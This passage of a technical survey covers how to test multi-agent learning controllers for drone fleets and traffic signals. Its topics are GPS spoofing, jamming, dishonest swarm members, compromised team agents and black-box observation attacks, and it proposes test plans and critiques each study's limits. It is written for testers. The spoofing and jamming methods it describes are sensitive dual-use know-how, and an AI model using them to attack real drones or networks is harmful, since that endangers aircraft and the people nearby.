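An $R$ of 0.35 means that each second's data has a 35% chance of being false, independently of the second before, not that 35% of spoofing attacks succeed. Two drones on crossing paths, each flying at 20 metres per second, take about 18 seconds to close a gap of 500 metres. With $R = 0.35$, an agent would still have accurate data for about 12 of those seconds and could correct its earlier mistakes. Real spoofing usually persists once it has succeeded, so the results near $R = 1$ are more relevant to real attacks.

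Zongo and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In a *drag-off* attack, the false position moves away from the true one slowly enough to look like ordinary flight. They expect their policy's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent. They also left out delayed and lost messages. They compared the robust policy only with the ordinary one, so the results don't show that their formula works better than slower adversarial training, or even training with random noise.

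They also prove a limit on the reward that false data can cost:

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a value, and $B$ limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities on true and false data. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an $R$ of 0.35 and a $B$ of 0.01, the limit is 4.9 $Q_{\max}$. This is uninformative because two values between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ can never differ by more than 2 $Q_{\max}$. At that $R$, the guarantee is informative only if $B$ is below about 0.0017. It limits the loss of average reward, but not the number of near mid-air collisions.

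### False alarms and false reassurance

The attack formula finds the false picture with the lowest value, the one that looks most dangerous, so it produces false alarms. These can cause harm, since a drone that brakes for a nonexistent conflict may slow into the path of the drone behind it. But a spoofer could also make a dangerous situation look safe, so that neither drone reacts. The formula never produces that picture because it scores the false positions as though the drones were really about to be in them. A tester can look for false reassurance by reversing the sign and using $S + \kappa \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla V(S))$.

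In other ways, the simulated attacker is stronger than a real spoofer. The formula corrupts each agent's observations separately, so one drone can appear in different places to different neighbours. Spoofing drone B's receiver cannot do that, because B broadcasts the same position to everyone. In the crossing example, if A received B's true position while B used the false one, both would slow down and pass within 28 metres of each other, not 88. Delayed messages could create a similar mismatch without an attacker, so it matters more that the study leaves them out.

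A simple speed check would also reject many of the simulated errors. These drones cannot fly faster than 36 metres per second, but a reported position that is accurate one second and off by 60 metres along both axes the next has jumped 85 metres.

### One learning drone among scripted traffic

Two studies from Cranfield University include spoofing, which the formula leaves out, but each has only one learning drone. The other aircraft are moving obstacles on set paths, so the results don't show how learning drones would coordinate with each other. Both studies assume that the drone receives the other aircraft's positions through ADS-B, the broadcast system used in crewed aviation. The US Remote ID rules, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, include a prohibition on ADS-B Out, the transmitting half of that system, so a US fleet would probably need another source of position data.

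In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained a drone on false observations that grew worse in small steps. At each step, they tried to keep the critic's prediction errors similar to those from the previous step. A prediction error is the gap between the target and the old estimate in a learning update; this gap was 6 in the first section's traffic-signal example. They measured the distance between two sets of errors by sorting both and averaging the gaps between matching entries. For the sets 1, 2, 6 and 2, 4, 6, the distance is (1 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.

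The next test added a constant false offset to the drone's position, a kind of error the policy had not been trained on. The policy completed 99% to 100% of its missions, while the best of the other robust methods completed 20% to 24%. An unhardened policy did better than several of the robust ones. Hardening a policy against one kind of false data can therefore make it worse against another, so testers should always include the unhardened policy in the comparison.

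A drone completed its mission if it reached the destination within 500 steps. Panda and colleagues warn that this does not measure collisions, so a drone could pass dangerously close to other aircraft and still succeed. The offset was also not entirely new to the policy. Panda and colleagues kept the version from an intermediate training stage because it avoided conflicts best, and the comparison they give to support that choice used a constant false offset.

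Panda and colleagues' other attack does make the drone appear to have more room than it has. It gradually moves the drone's apparent position up to 8 metres away from the nearest obstacle. Most policies still reached the destination, and the curriculum-trained policy's median step count was up to 22% lower than that of the best competing robust policy. The paper reports rewards, flight times and the gap between apparent and true clearance, but it gives the true clearance itself, which matters most for a separation test, only for representative flights.

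The paper also offers a proof that the policy will cope with any new attack that produces prediction errors similar to those in the last stage of training. The proof assumes that similar errors imply similar traffic situations, but the standard theorem shows the converse, that similar situations produce similar errors. Two completely different situations can produce the same error, so a safety case should not rely on this guarantee.

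*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) switches between five policies. One was trained normally, and the other four were trained with an adversary that controlled 10% to 40% of each action. The switching rule, discounted Thompson sampling, keeps a running score of each policy's successes and failures. It draws a random number for each policy from a distribution based on that score and uses the policy with the highest draw. The rule usually picks policies with good records, but it still sometimes tries uncertain ones. Old results lose 20% of their weight at every update, so the rule can change its choice when the attack changes.

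A policy's score measures how little false data changes its value estimates, not how safely the drone flies. Panda and Guo call the system "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack, but it improves only by finding the best of its five policies, which do not themselves improve. In tests with four obstacles and an attacker who calculated changes from the policy's gradients, switching between policies produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training and about 10% more than another robust method. For spoofing, they report higher rewards but not the number of conflicts. They leave fleets of several learning drones to future work.

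### Spoofing one drone so that another crashes

A test with one learning drone cannot reveal a failure in which the spoofed drone stays safe and a neighbour crashes. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman's *SwarmFuzz* (2023) searches for such failures in simulated swarms, and their *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) adds a better search. Both use *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. Each drone in these swarms follows hand-written rules instead of learning. The rules balance reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying in formation.

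The attacker can shift the apparent position of only one drone, by a constant 5 or 10 metres to one side. The study assumes that the attacker knows the control rules, the planned route and the location of the obstacle, but cannot change the drones' messages. In one example with five drones, drone 5 is about to pass to the right of an obstacle when false signals make drone 4 move away. The formation rule pulls drone 5 towards drone 4, and in this swarm that pull outweighs the rule for avoiding obstacles, so drone 5 hits the obstacle. Every drone received the same position for drone 4, so a check for conflicting messages would not have detected the attack.

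The newer search first runs each mission twice for every pair of drones, once without spoofing and once with one of them spoofed throughout. If the other drone passes an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the other, some intermediate duration of spoofing should send it into the obstacle. The search then repeatedly halves the range of durations until it finds a crash.

The table gives the share of 100 missions in which the newer search found a failure. A failure is either a collision that does not involve the spoofed drone or a drone that stops making progress. The two sets of control rules, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber, are named after their creators. Without spoofing, no mission had a collision.

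| Control rules | False offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 metres | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 metres | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 metres | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 metres | 75% | 99% | 100% |

These offsets are well below the 60 metres that Zongo and colleagues allowed. Yao and colleagues note that most spoofing detectors ignore shifts of less than 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors are about as large. Larger swarms failed more often, probably because their drones fly closer together. The table is not a fair comparison of the two sets of rules because the Vicsek swarms flew past one obstacle, while the Olfati-Saber swarms explored an area with 14.

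The older search found no failures under the Olfati-Saber rules, but the newer search found them in 61% to 100% of cases on the same kinds of mission. This is the most useful result for testers because the older search reports a mission as resilient when it finds no failures. It ranked pairs of drones by a model of their influence on one another, and the model didn't suit those swarms.

Yao and colleagues expect the newer method to work with other decentralised controllers, since it only has to run the swarm and observe which way each drone passes. For learned agents that change only their speed, the tester would instead look for a change in which drone crosses first. In the crossing example, B crosses first with accurate data and A crosses first with the 50-metre offset. Repeatedly halving the offset wouldn't lead to a collision in this example, because the agents' choices switch abruptly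 once the offset passes 40 metres, and the closest approach drops straight from 144 metres to 88. A tester should therefore measure the closest approach on both sides of each switch, as well as look for a crash between them.

### Tests for a delivery fleet

For the hypothetical fleet of ten delivery drones, a reasonable first test gives one drone at a time a constant false offset and sends the same false position to every drone that receives its broadcasts. Ten drones, eight compass directions and offsets of 10, 30 and 50 metres make 240 cases, and one case with accurate data brings the total to 241. With eight traffic patterns and five trained teams, as in the signal tests, this requires 9,640 runs, or about five hours of computing. The directions should cover both false alarms, where drones appear closer together than they are, and false reassurance, where they appear farther apart.

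In each run, testers should record the closest true approach separately for the nine pairs that include the spoofed drone and the 36 that don't. A failure in the second group means that the error has spread through the other drones' reactions, as it did in the swarms.

The next test replaces the constant offset with a drift of 1 metre per second that stops at 50 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would appear to fly at 19 or 21, which is hard to distinguish from a change in the wind. By the time the drift stops, the drone has flown a kilometre and may have met several others. The tester should vary when the drift begins, because an encounter halfway through the drift may be worse than one at the end. The tester should then repeat the worst cases with some messages late or missing.

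In all these studies, the researchers added errors to the position data in software and used no satellite receiver. Replaying the worst cases on flight hardware would show whether a real receiver accepts the drift, and whether its error estimate gives any warning before two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

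## Testing drone communication networks against jamming and lost links

A drone that serves as a relay or a flying base station has two kinds of radio link. Its service links carry other people's data, and its command link carries instructions from the ground and status reports back. A jammer can disrupt both. Losing the command link is more serious because it can create a hazard, not just interrupt service.

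### How a jammer cuts a link

A link works when the wanted signal is strong enough compared with everything else that reaches the receiver. The *signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio* (SINR) measures this:

$$\mathrm{SINR} = \frac{S}{N + I_{\text{team}} + I_{\text{jam}}}$$

Here $S$ is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, $N$ is background noise, $I_{\text{team}}$ is interference from the team's own transmitters on the same channel, and $I_{\text{jam}}$ is the jammer's power. The SINR replaces the SNR in the capacity formula from the first section.

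Suppose a user 2 kilometres from a base station sends data through a drone halfway between them. Each link has a 1 MHz channel, all transmitters have equal power, and a signal that has travelled 1 kilometre is 100 times as strong as the noise. The example ignores the drone's height. Without jamming, each link can carry 6.7 megabits per second.

A jammer of the same power then starts transmitting on both channels from 1 kilometre beyond the user. It is 2 kilometres from the drone, so its signal arrives there with a quarter of the power of the user's signal. The SINR at the drone falls from 100 to 100 ÷ (1 + 25) = 3.8, and the user's link drops to 2.3 megabits per second. The station is farther from the jammer, so the second link still carries 3.2 megabits per second.

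The team can respond by changing its channel, power, routing or position. Switching to a clear channel would restore the full 6.7 megabits per second. Doubling every transmitter's power would raise the relay's capacity only to 3.1. Routing the data through another drone would help if that drone has better links. Retreating 200 metres from the jammer would reduce the capacity to 2.1, because the drone would also move away from the user. Moving 250 metres towards the user, and so towards the jammer, would raise it to 2.65.

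### Five relay drones and two fixed jammers

In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained five simulated drones to relay data between five pairs of moving ground vehicles in a square 120 metres across. Two fixed jammers transmit constantly at twice the drones' highest power. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves in one of six directions, and chooses one of three power levels.

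During training, a central critic $V$ estimates the team's future reward from the positions of all the drones and vehicles. The *advantage* measures how much better a step went than the critic expected:

$$A_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each drone's Q-learning target then combines its own reward $r_{i,t}$ with the team's advantage:

$$y_i = r_{i,t} + \lambda A_t + \gamma Q_i(o_{i,t+1}, a^*)$$

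Here $a^*$ is the drone's best next action, and $\lambda$ sets how much the team's result counts. The advantage is the same for all five drones, so it does not identify which of them helped.

The trained team carried more data than several hand-written rules, most of which sent each drone towards the midpoint between its nearest pair of vehicles. The size of the gain is unclear, because the abstract reports about 50% while the results section reports "above 150% and nearly 200%". All the figures come from one training run with one random seed. The team also had almost no collisions, but every controller in the comparison had a safety mask that blocked moves about to cause a collision.

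Early in training, the drones moved away from the jammers, but later they moved closer again to serve the vehicles better. Nguyen and colleagues call this an emergent anti-jamming strategy. However, the example above shows that simple geometry can favour the same move. They report no run without jammers, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour is a response to jamming.

The drones never observe the jammers, but they do observe their own positions, so they could learn which places have poor reception. That knowledge would be useless once a jammer moved. The two jammers were only 8.5 metres apart, which gave the drones little variety to learn from. A tester should freeze the trained policy, then move the jammers to see whether it still works.

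The simulator leaves out which way each antenna points. An ordinary multi-rotor drone has to tilt to fly sideways, and its antenna tilts with it. *Communications-Aware NMPC for Multi-Rotor Aerial Relay Networks Under Jamming Interference* (Silano, Bonilla Licea and colleagues, 2026) models a relay with a rod antenna, which transmits best at right angles to the rod and hardly at all along it. The paper's controller, which does not learn, accounts for this when planning each movement. With one relay and one jammer, it raised the lowest capacity nearly a hundredfold but the average only moderately. A test that records only average throughput would miss most of that improvement.

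### Jammers that react, move and learn

Fixed jammers are the easiest to learn to avoid. In their survey *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe a shift towards jammers that learn how drones fly and communicate, then adapt. They list unfamiliar jammers and slow training among the main unsolved problems.

*Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulates a jammer that reacts but does not learn. The jammer listens to one channel at a time. If it detects more power than a threshold, it stays or hops to the next channel with set probabilities, and resets the threshold. Up to ten transmitters, each with its own receiver, choose their channels and power levels.

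The team trains with QMIX, a method that combines the agents' separate values $Q_i$ into a team value $Q_{\text{tot}}$, subject to one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

A rise in one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's value. The agents can maximize the team's value without exchanging messages if each chooses its own highest-valued action.

Abolhassani and colleagues compared QMIX with an ideal controller that always knows what the jammer is doing. QMIX came close to the ideal when ten pairs had ten channels, but fell further behind when they had only four. In a harder version, with fading signals and channels that distant pairs could share, QMIX beat two simple rules by more than 50% with ten pairs on four channels.

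Total throughput can hide pairs that get no service. With four channels and no sharing, the ideal controller gives three pairs full power, has one transmit at low power on the jammed channel, and silences the other six. The learned agents do switch channels, so different pairs may be silent at different times, but a tester should record each pair's longest period without service. The jammer hops in the same order in training and in testing. Changing that order would show whether the team has learned to deal with jamming or only memorised one hopping sequence.

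*Resilient Path Planning for UAVs in Data Collection under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang and Gursoy, 2024), a paper in the survey by Yang and colleagues, simulates one learning drone that collects data from ground sensors and tests it against a flying jammer that also learns. A trip succeeds if the drone arrives on time without a collision. The table also gives the share of data collected on successful trips.

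| Jammer | Success, original policy | Data collected | Success, retrained policy | Data collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% | – | – |
| Fixed, 0.33 milliwatts, five positions | 84.8–97.2% | 96.1–99.8% | 98.6–99.1% | 99.8–100% |
| Flying and learning, 0.33 milliwatts | 7.6% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 71.5% |
| Flying and learning, 0.1 milliwatts | 33.7% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 82.3% |

At the same power, the flying jammer did far more damage than the fixed one. Its ability to fly may explain this more than its ability to learn, because a jammer close to the drone needs little power. Wang and Gursoy did not test a jammer that follows the drone by a fixed rule. Testers should try that kind of jammer first, since the crudest attack on the Cologne traffic signal did as much harm as the more sophisticated ones.

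Retraining restored most of the performance, although the retrained drones also had more time to finish. The policy trained against the stronger jammer handled unfamiliar jammers better, succeeding on 95% to 99% of trips against three other learned jammers, compared with 82% to 87% for the policy trained against the weaker jammer.

But every jammer had learned to attack the original policies, and none were trained against the retrained ones. The high success rates therefore show that the drone can beat a jammer that has stopped learning. A stricter test would freeze the retrained policy, train a new jammer against it, and report the result before retraining the policy again.

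### Dishonest members and false agreement

Drones that look for a clear channel can pool what they sense. Each reports the channel as "occupied" or "free" to a *fusion centre*, a computer that combines the reports. A majority vote can tolerate some dishonest drones.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, studied swarms in which honest drones also imitate their neighbours. There are $\beta$ dishonest drones for each honest one, and each dishonest drone reverses its report with probability $P_a$. Every sensor is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of honest drones that have picked up the habit of reversing their reports is $p$. Ignoring a small effect of the rewards for agreement, it changes at the rate

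$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + (1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{p+\beta P_a}{1+\beta} - p$$

The fraction is the share of all neighbours that reverse their reports. The term $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is the chance that exactly one of two drones has sensed wrongly. When that happens, an honest neighbour looks like one that reverses its reports, and one that reverses its reports looks honest.

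Suppose 10% of sensor readings are wrong, there is one dishonest drone for every two honest ones, and the dishonest drones reverse 80% of their reports. If every honest drone chooses again in each round, $p$ rises from 0 to 35%, then 50%, then 56%, and settles at 61%. The share of all reports that are wrong rises from about 31% to about 64%, so the majority is right at the start but wrong by the end.

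With perfect sensors, $p$ settles at exactly $P_a$, so the honest drones end up reversing their reports as often as the dishonest ones. Dishonest drones never imitate anyone, so having fewer of them only slows this down. With imperfect sensors, $p$ still ends above one half whenever $P_a$ is above one half, no matter how few drones are dishonest.

Reputation scores fail for a related reason. They reward drones that agree with the group's decision, so when that decision is wrong, they penalise the accurate drones.

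The proposed defence uses the equation to predict how often honest drones are misreporting at each moment, then chooses the answer under which the received reports are most likely. If it predicts that most reports are wrong, it can reject the majority answer. In simulations of 500 drones with $P_a = 0.8$, the defence was right at least 99.95% of the time, while voting and reputation methods were right less than 0.4% of the time. At $P_a = 0.3$, all the methods were right more than 99% of the time.

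These simulations test an imitation rule rather than a learned controller, and the rule itself causes much of the misreporting. Even with no dishonest drones, half the swarm ended up misreporting and voting was no better than chance, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge is a property of their model. A designer could avoid the problem by having every drone send its original reading to the fusion centre before it exchanges reports with its neighbours. In the example, this would keep the share of wrong reports at 31%.

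The defence also needs estimates of $\beta$ and $P_a$. It stayed above 99% accuracy when both estimates were off by 20%, but the attackers' behaviour never changed during a run. If attackers reversed 80% of their reports for a while and then only 30%, the fusion centre could keep rejecting a majority that had become correct. Testers should therefore include runs in which the reversal rate drops partway through.

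### What a command link must deliver

Communications engineers describe a command link by four properties. *Availability* is the share of time the link works. *Continuity* is the chance that it keeps working through an operation once the operation has started. *Latency* is the delay before a message arrives, and *integrity* is the degree to which messages arrive without undetected errors.

*TS 22.125* (2023), from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, sets communication requirements for drones. Its chapter *Performance requirements* covers two common ways of controlling a drone. If the ground sends only route points, at most one message a second, each must arrive within 1 second. If a pilot steers directly, messages are sent every 40 milliseconds and must arrive within 40 milliseconds. Both need 99.9% reliability. For broadcasts between drones, the chapter *Requirements for Remote Identification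 of UAS* requires at least ten messages a second, a delay of at most 100 milliseconds and a range of up to 600 metres.

A drone that runs its learned policy on board may need only route points from the ground, so the 1-second limit could be enough for its command link. Messages between drones need the tighter limit if the policy uses them to keep the drones apart.

A message delivery rate such as 99.9% does not show how long a drone could be out of contact. At one message a second, it allows 36 failures in ten hours of flight. These may do no harm if they are spread out, but 36 in a row would leave a drone out of contact for 36 seconds, during which it would fly 720 metres at 20 metres per second.

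Aviation rules set general requirements for drone communication links but often let the operator choose the numerical values. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, adopted its first international standards for these links in 2021 and asked states to report any differences between their national rules and the standards before 26 October 2026. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, expects the operator to define the integrity and availability that each use needs.

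The main US system standard is DO-377B, which the standards body RTCA issued in December 2023. According to the catalogue GlobalSpec, it does not apply to flights under Part 107, the ordinary US rules for small drones. The FAA's draft equipment standard, *TSO-C213a* (2022), refers to the earlier edition, DO-377A, so a test plan should state which edition it uses. RTCA has also issued DO-406 for ultra-high-frequency command radios, as Warwick reports in *UAS C2 Link Standard Anticipates BVLOS Rollout*.

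A backup link can help meet these requirements. The FAA's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* describes flight tests of a drone system with three links. A dedicated aviation radio was available 90.19% of the time, a mobile network 97.37% and a satellite link 98.51%. Switching between them raised availability to 99.98%. If the links had failed independently, availability would have been about 99.996%, and the system would have been without a link roughly a fifth as often. Shared causes such as terrain, or delays in switching, could explain the difference. A jammer that covers several bands could also make links fail together.

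The speed of switching matters too. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) jammed the Wi-Fi link of a real ground robot for five seconds at a time. Recovery took 2.5 seconds on average with one radio, which had to disconnect and join another band, and 0.14 seconds with two radios that stayed connected throughout. Using two radios also reduced the robot's typical path error from 2.84 centimetres to 0.60. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel about 50 metres during the slower recovery and 3 metres during the faster one. Recovery was timed from when the robot declared an attack, so these figures exclude the time needed to detect jamming. The jammer was simple and stayed on one frequency.

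### When the command link stays down

A drone should respond differently to a short gap in communication than to a lost link. Sierra Leone's rules, in SLCAA's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), define an *interruption* as a temporary loss, an excessive delay or inadequate integrity that lasts no longer than a set decision time. If the problem lasts longer, the drone should begin a planned response, such as holding its position, returning to base or landing at a chosen site.

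The decision time, which is how long a drone waits before treating its link as lost, must be long enough that a relay drone doesn't stop serving its users at every brief fade, but if it is too long, the drone may leave its approved airspace before responding. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 100 metres during a 5-second decision time. The operator also has to specify what happens if the link returns during the response, since a drone at the edge of coverage could otherwise keep switching between its mission and the trip home.

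### Messages that arrive late, out of order or not at all

A test that only switches the link between drones on or off would miss delayed and reordered messages. If a drone is flying at 20 metres per second, a position report that arrives 100 milliseconds late is off by 2 metres, and one that arrives a second late is off by 20 metres. Suppose a drone reports that it is 400, 398 and then 396 metres from a crossing point. If the last two messages arrive in the wrong order, the drone appears to jump forward and then fly backwards. Sequence numbers let the receiver discard the older message.

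When a message doesn't arrive, the software still has to fill its place in the observation. If it enters zero for a neighbour's relative position, the policy may react as though the neighbour were at the drone's own position. If it keeps the last value, the neighbour appears to hover. The tester needs to find out which method the software uses and whether the policy was trained with it.

The pattern of losses matters as much as their number. A simple model switches between a good state, in which every message arrives, and a bad state, in which none does. If $g$ is the chance per message of entering the bad state and $b$ the chance of leaving it, then

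$$\text{share lost} = \frac{g}{g+b}, \qquad \text{average outage} = \frac{1}{b}\ \text{messages}$$

At ten messages a second, an average outage of 2 seconds spans 20 messages, so the chance of an outage ending at each message is $b = 0.05$. Setting the chance of one starting to $g = 0.0005$ gives a loss of about 1%, with one outage roughly every 200 seconds. Independent losses at the same rate would almost never remove even five messages in a row, so a drone team could pass a test that uses them and still fail during a 2-second outage.

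The plan below is for a hypothetical team of five relay drones. Each test uses a frozen policy.

| Disturbance | Levels | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed jammer | 36 positions not used in training, at three power levels | Each user's longest outage |
| Following jammer | Stays near one drone, at the same three power levels | Each user's longest outage; closest approach between drones |
| Learning jammer | Trained against the frozen policy, and again after any retraining | The same, before the team adapts |
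| False channel reports | One dishonest drone that reverses 30%, 50% or 80% of its reports, then one that changes its rate | Share of correct decisions about the channel |
| Late messages | 100 milliseconds, 500 milliseconds and 1 second | Closest approach between drones |
| Messages out of order | Neighbouring messages swapped, with and without sequence numbers | Unnecessary manoeuvres |
| Missing messages | 1% and 10%, scattered and in 2-second outages | Closest approach; each user's longest outage |
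| Lost command link | Each drone, each of the ten pairs, then all five together | Time until the planned response begins; distance flown outside the approved airspace; closest approach |

The fixed-jammer test has 109 cases, including one without a jammer. Testing five trained teams on every case with each of eight patterns of user movement takes 4,360 runs, or a little over two hours on the 32-core computer used in the earlier examples.

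Tests of a five-drone team need to cut all five command links at once, because one jammer near the control station could do the same. A lost-link procedure that is safe for one drone may then send all five to the same landing site at the same height. Separate return heights and landing sites would reduce the risk of collision, but the drones would still all leave at once and end the team's coverage, so the operator also needs to decide whether some may stay in place longer than others.

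## Testing and training the team as a whole

The tests in the last four sections all disturb part of the system, such as a vehicle report, a detector, a position or a radio link. A team can also fail when every part works correctly, as in the first section, where two crossing drones both slowed down and still passed within 28 metres. Simulating random encounters will eventually expose such failures, but a well-trained team fails rarely, so most simulations won't show one.

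### Agents that disagree about the same situation

Gross and colleagues search for these failures with DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values". In a team trained on a shared reward, all agents' estimates of the total reward from a given situation should be roughly the same. If one agent's best action has an estimated value of 100 and another's has a value of 20, at least one estimate must be wrong, so the situation is worth simulating.

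For a team of any size, DisQ adds up the differences between every pair of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j}\left|\max_a Q_i(o_i,a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j,a)\right|$$

With two agents at 100 and 20, $D$ is 80. A third agent at 90 would raise it to 80 + 10 + 70 = 160. The tester first measures $D$ at the start of 25 ordinary runs and sets a threshold that about a tenth of starting situations should exceed. The tester then generates new starting situations and simulates only those above the threshold. Checking a situation takes one calculation per agent and no simulation.

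Gross and colleagues tried DisQ in four small games, none of which involves traffic or drones. In the first, two to six agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. In the second, a speaker that cannot move tells a listener which landmark to visit. In the third, agents collect coins on a grid, and in the fourth, a knight and a wizard hold off zombies. The researchers generated starting situations either at random or with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the situations that led to the worst scores and varies them. They counted an episode as a failure if its score fell within roughly the worst 5% of scores from random testing.

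The table gives the share of simulated episodes that failed in five of the 16 combinations of game, team size and training method.

| Game | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | Separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Landmarks, 2 agents | Separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | Shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
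| Landmarks, 4 agents | Shared | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Knight and wizard | Separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

In the speaker game, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found a failure every 4.4 simulations, compared with every 9.3 for the genetic algorithm alone and every 20 for random testing. But the genetic algorithm alone found more failures in total (2,691 against 1,008) because it simulated all 25,000 candidates, while DisQ let through only 4,444. DisQ is therefore most useful when simulations are slow and new starting situations are quick to generate. It can also discard most of the failures that another search would have found, as the third row shows.

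The method makes three assumptions. First, each agent must have its own value for every action, which deep Q-learning provides but PPO does not. Second, the tester must be able to read those values, which may be impossible for an agency that buys a sealed product. Third, the starting situation must affect how the episode ends. Starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in scores in the knight and wizard game, compared with 7.0% in the two-agent landmark game, which helps explain why DisQ did not help in the knight and wizard game.

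A shared reward also matters for DisQ. DisQ's advantage shrank as Gross and colleagues replaced more of the shared reward with local rewards, and it practically vanished once local rewards made up more than 90% of the total. The separate junction agents in the Bristol study counted only their own queues, so an agent with a long queue and one with an empty road can be expected to disagree.

DisQ also works well only on well-trained agents. When the agents' shared network had completed a tenth of its training, only 2.7% of the episodes that DisQ selected from random starts failed, a lower rate than under plain random testing. After full training, 7.7% failed. DisQ is therefore poorly suited to comparing early versions of a controller.

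Some disagreements appear only after an episode has begun. In the two-agent landmark game with separate networks, 22% of failures had a large gap at the start, 60% developed one later and 18% never had one. A monitor could measure the gap throughout an episode, but it would have raised an alarm in 38% of the successes as well as 82% of the failures. With a shared network, it would have raised alarms almost equally often in successes and failures.

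Agents can also agree and all be wrong. In one selected episode, both agents predicted a score of about −40, differing by only 4.5, but the team scored −83. A low score does not prove a coordination failure, because one agent acting badly alone can also cause it. Still, in the same game with separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes.

For the hypothetical delivery fleet, a tester could generate 30,000 encounters and simulate the 3,000 with the largest gaps. This would be a search for failures, so it could not replace the 3,000 random encounters in the earlier test plan.

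### One member that steers the others

A *compromised agent* can worsen its teammates' decisions as well as neglect its own job. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one team member to draw the others into bad decisions. The term "minority influence" comes from social psychology, where it means that a few people sway a majority.

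The attacker controls one agent's actions. It can't alter what the other agents observe, read their weights or choose which agent to take over. It can train in a simulator that reveals the full state, but once deployed it receives only the observations of the agent it controls. The other agents' policies stay fixed throughout.

To steer its teammates, the attacker needs a measure of its influence on them. An obvious candidate is *mutual information*, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about what another will do next:

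$$I = H(\text{teammate's next action}) - H(\text{teammate's next action} \mid \text{attacker's action})$$

Here $H$ measures unpredictability, given the current state and the other agents' actions. An attacker can make the second term small, and so raise $I$, without influencing anyone, by matching its own actions to what its teammate was going to do anyway. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore dropped the second term. They also trained a second learner to pick, for each teammate, the action that would hurt the team most in the long run, and rewarded the attacker for moving its teammates towards those actions.

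The attack did more damage than four earlier methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the tasks were battles in the video game StarCraft II, and in the other six, each agent controlled some of a simulated robot's joints. In one battle, the teammates split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times and stopped concentrating their fire on one target.

The researchers also tested the new attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one robot left the group and joined the attacker. This is useful evidence that a compromised member can mislead a physical team, although the damage was modest and the robots moved slowly indoors.

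Crude attacks test a team less well than they tested the Cologne junction, where the attacker could only add vehicles to two queues. A compromised team member can choose its action at every step, and the hardware test suggests that merely leaving the team may do little harm. A junction stuck on one phase is still a sensible first test. The next test should use a trained attacker that times its release of platoons of vehicles, since the Bristol signals coordinated through the platoons passing between them.

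Li, Guo and colleagues always compromised the first agent in the team. A tester should train a separate attacker for each position, because a compromised junction in the middle of a corridor may do more harm than one at the end.

### Attackers who know very little

An attacker can also disrupt cooperation by giving team members conflicting information. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) studied how little such an attacker needs to know. They considered two kinds of attacker, neither with access to the agents' actions, rewards, weights or training simulator.

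One attacker can read and alter the agents' observations. Members of a team often observe related things, so a neural network $f$ can learn to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from all the others, $o_{-i}$. With $n$ agents, its average error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert f(o_{-i}) - o_i\rVert^2$$

When one junction releases six cars, the next should soon count about six arrivals. An attack called Misalign searches for small changes that maximize the prediction error, so that the agents' observations are no longer consistent with each other.

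The other attacker can add errors but can't read anything. The Hadamard attack, named after a type of matrix, gives each agent a different pattern of errors, so that no two patterns point in the same direction. With two agents that each receive two numbers, it might raise both numbers for one agent, and raise the first and lower the second for the other. Testers can use it as a slightly harder test than random noise that requires no more information.

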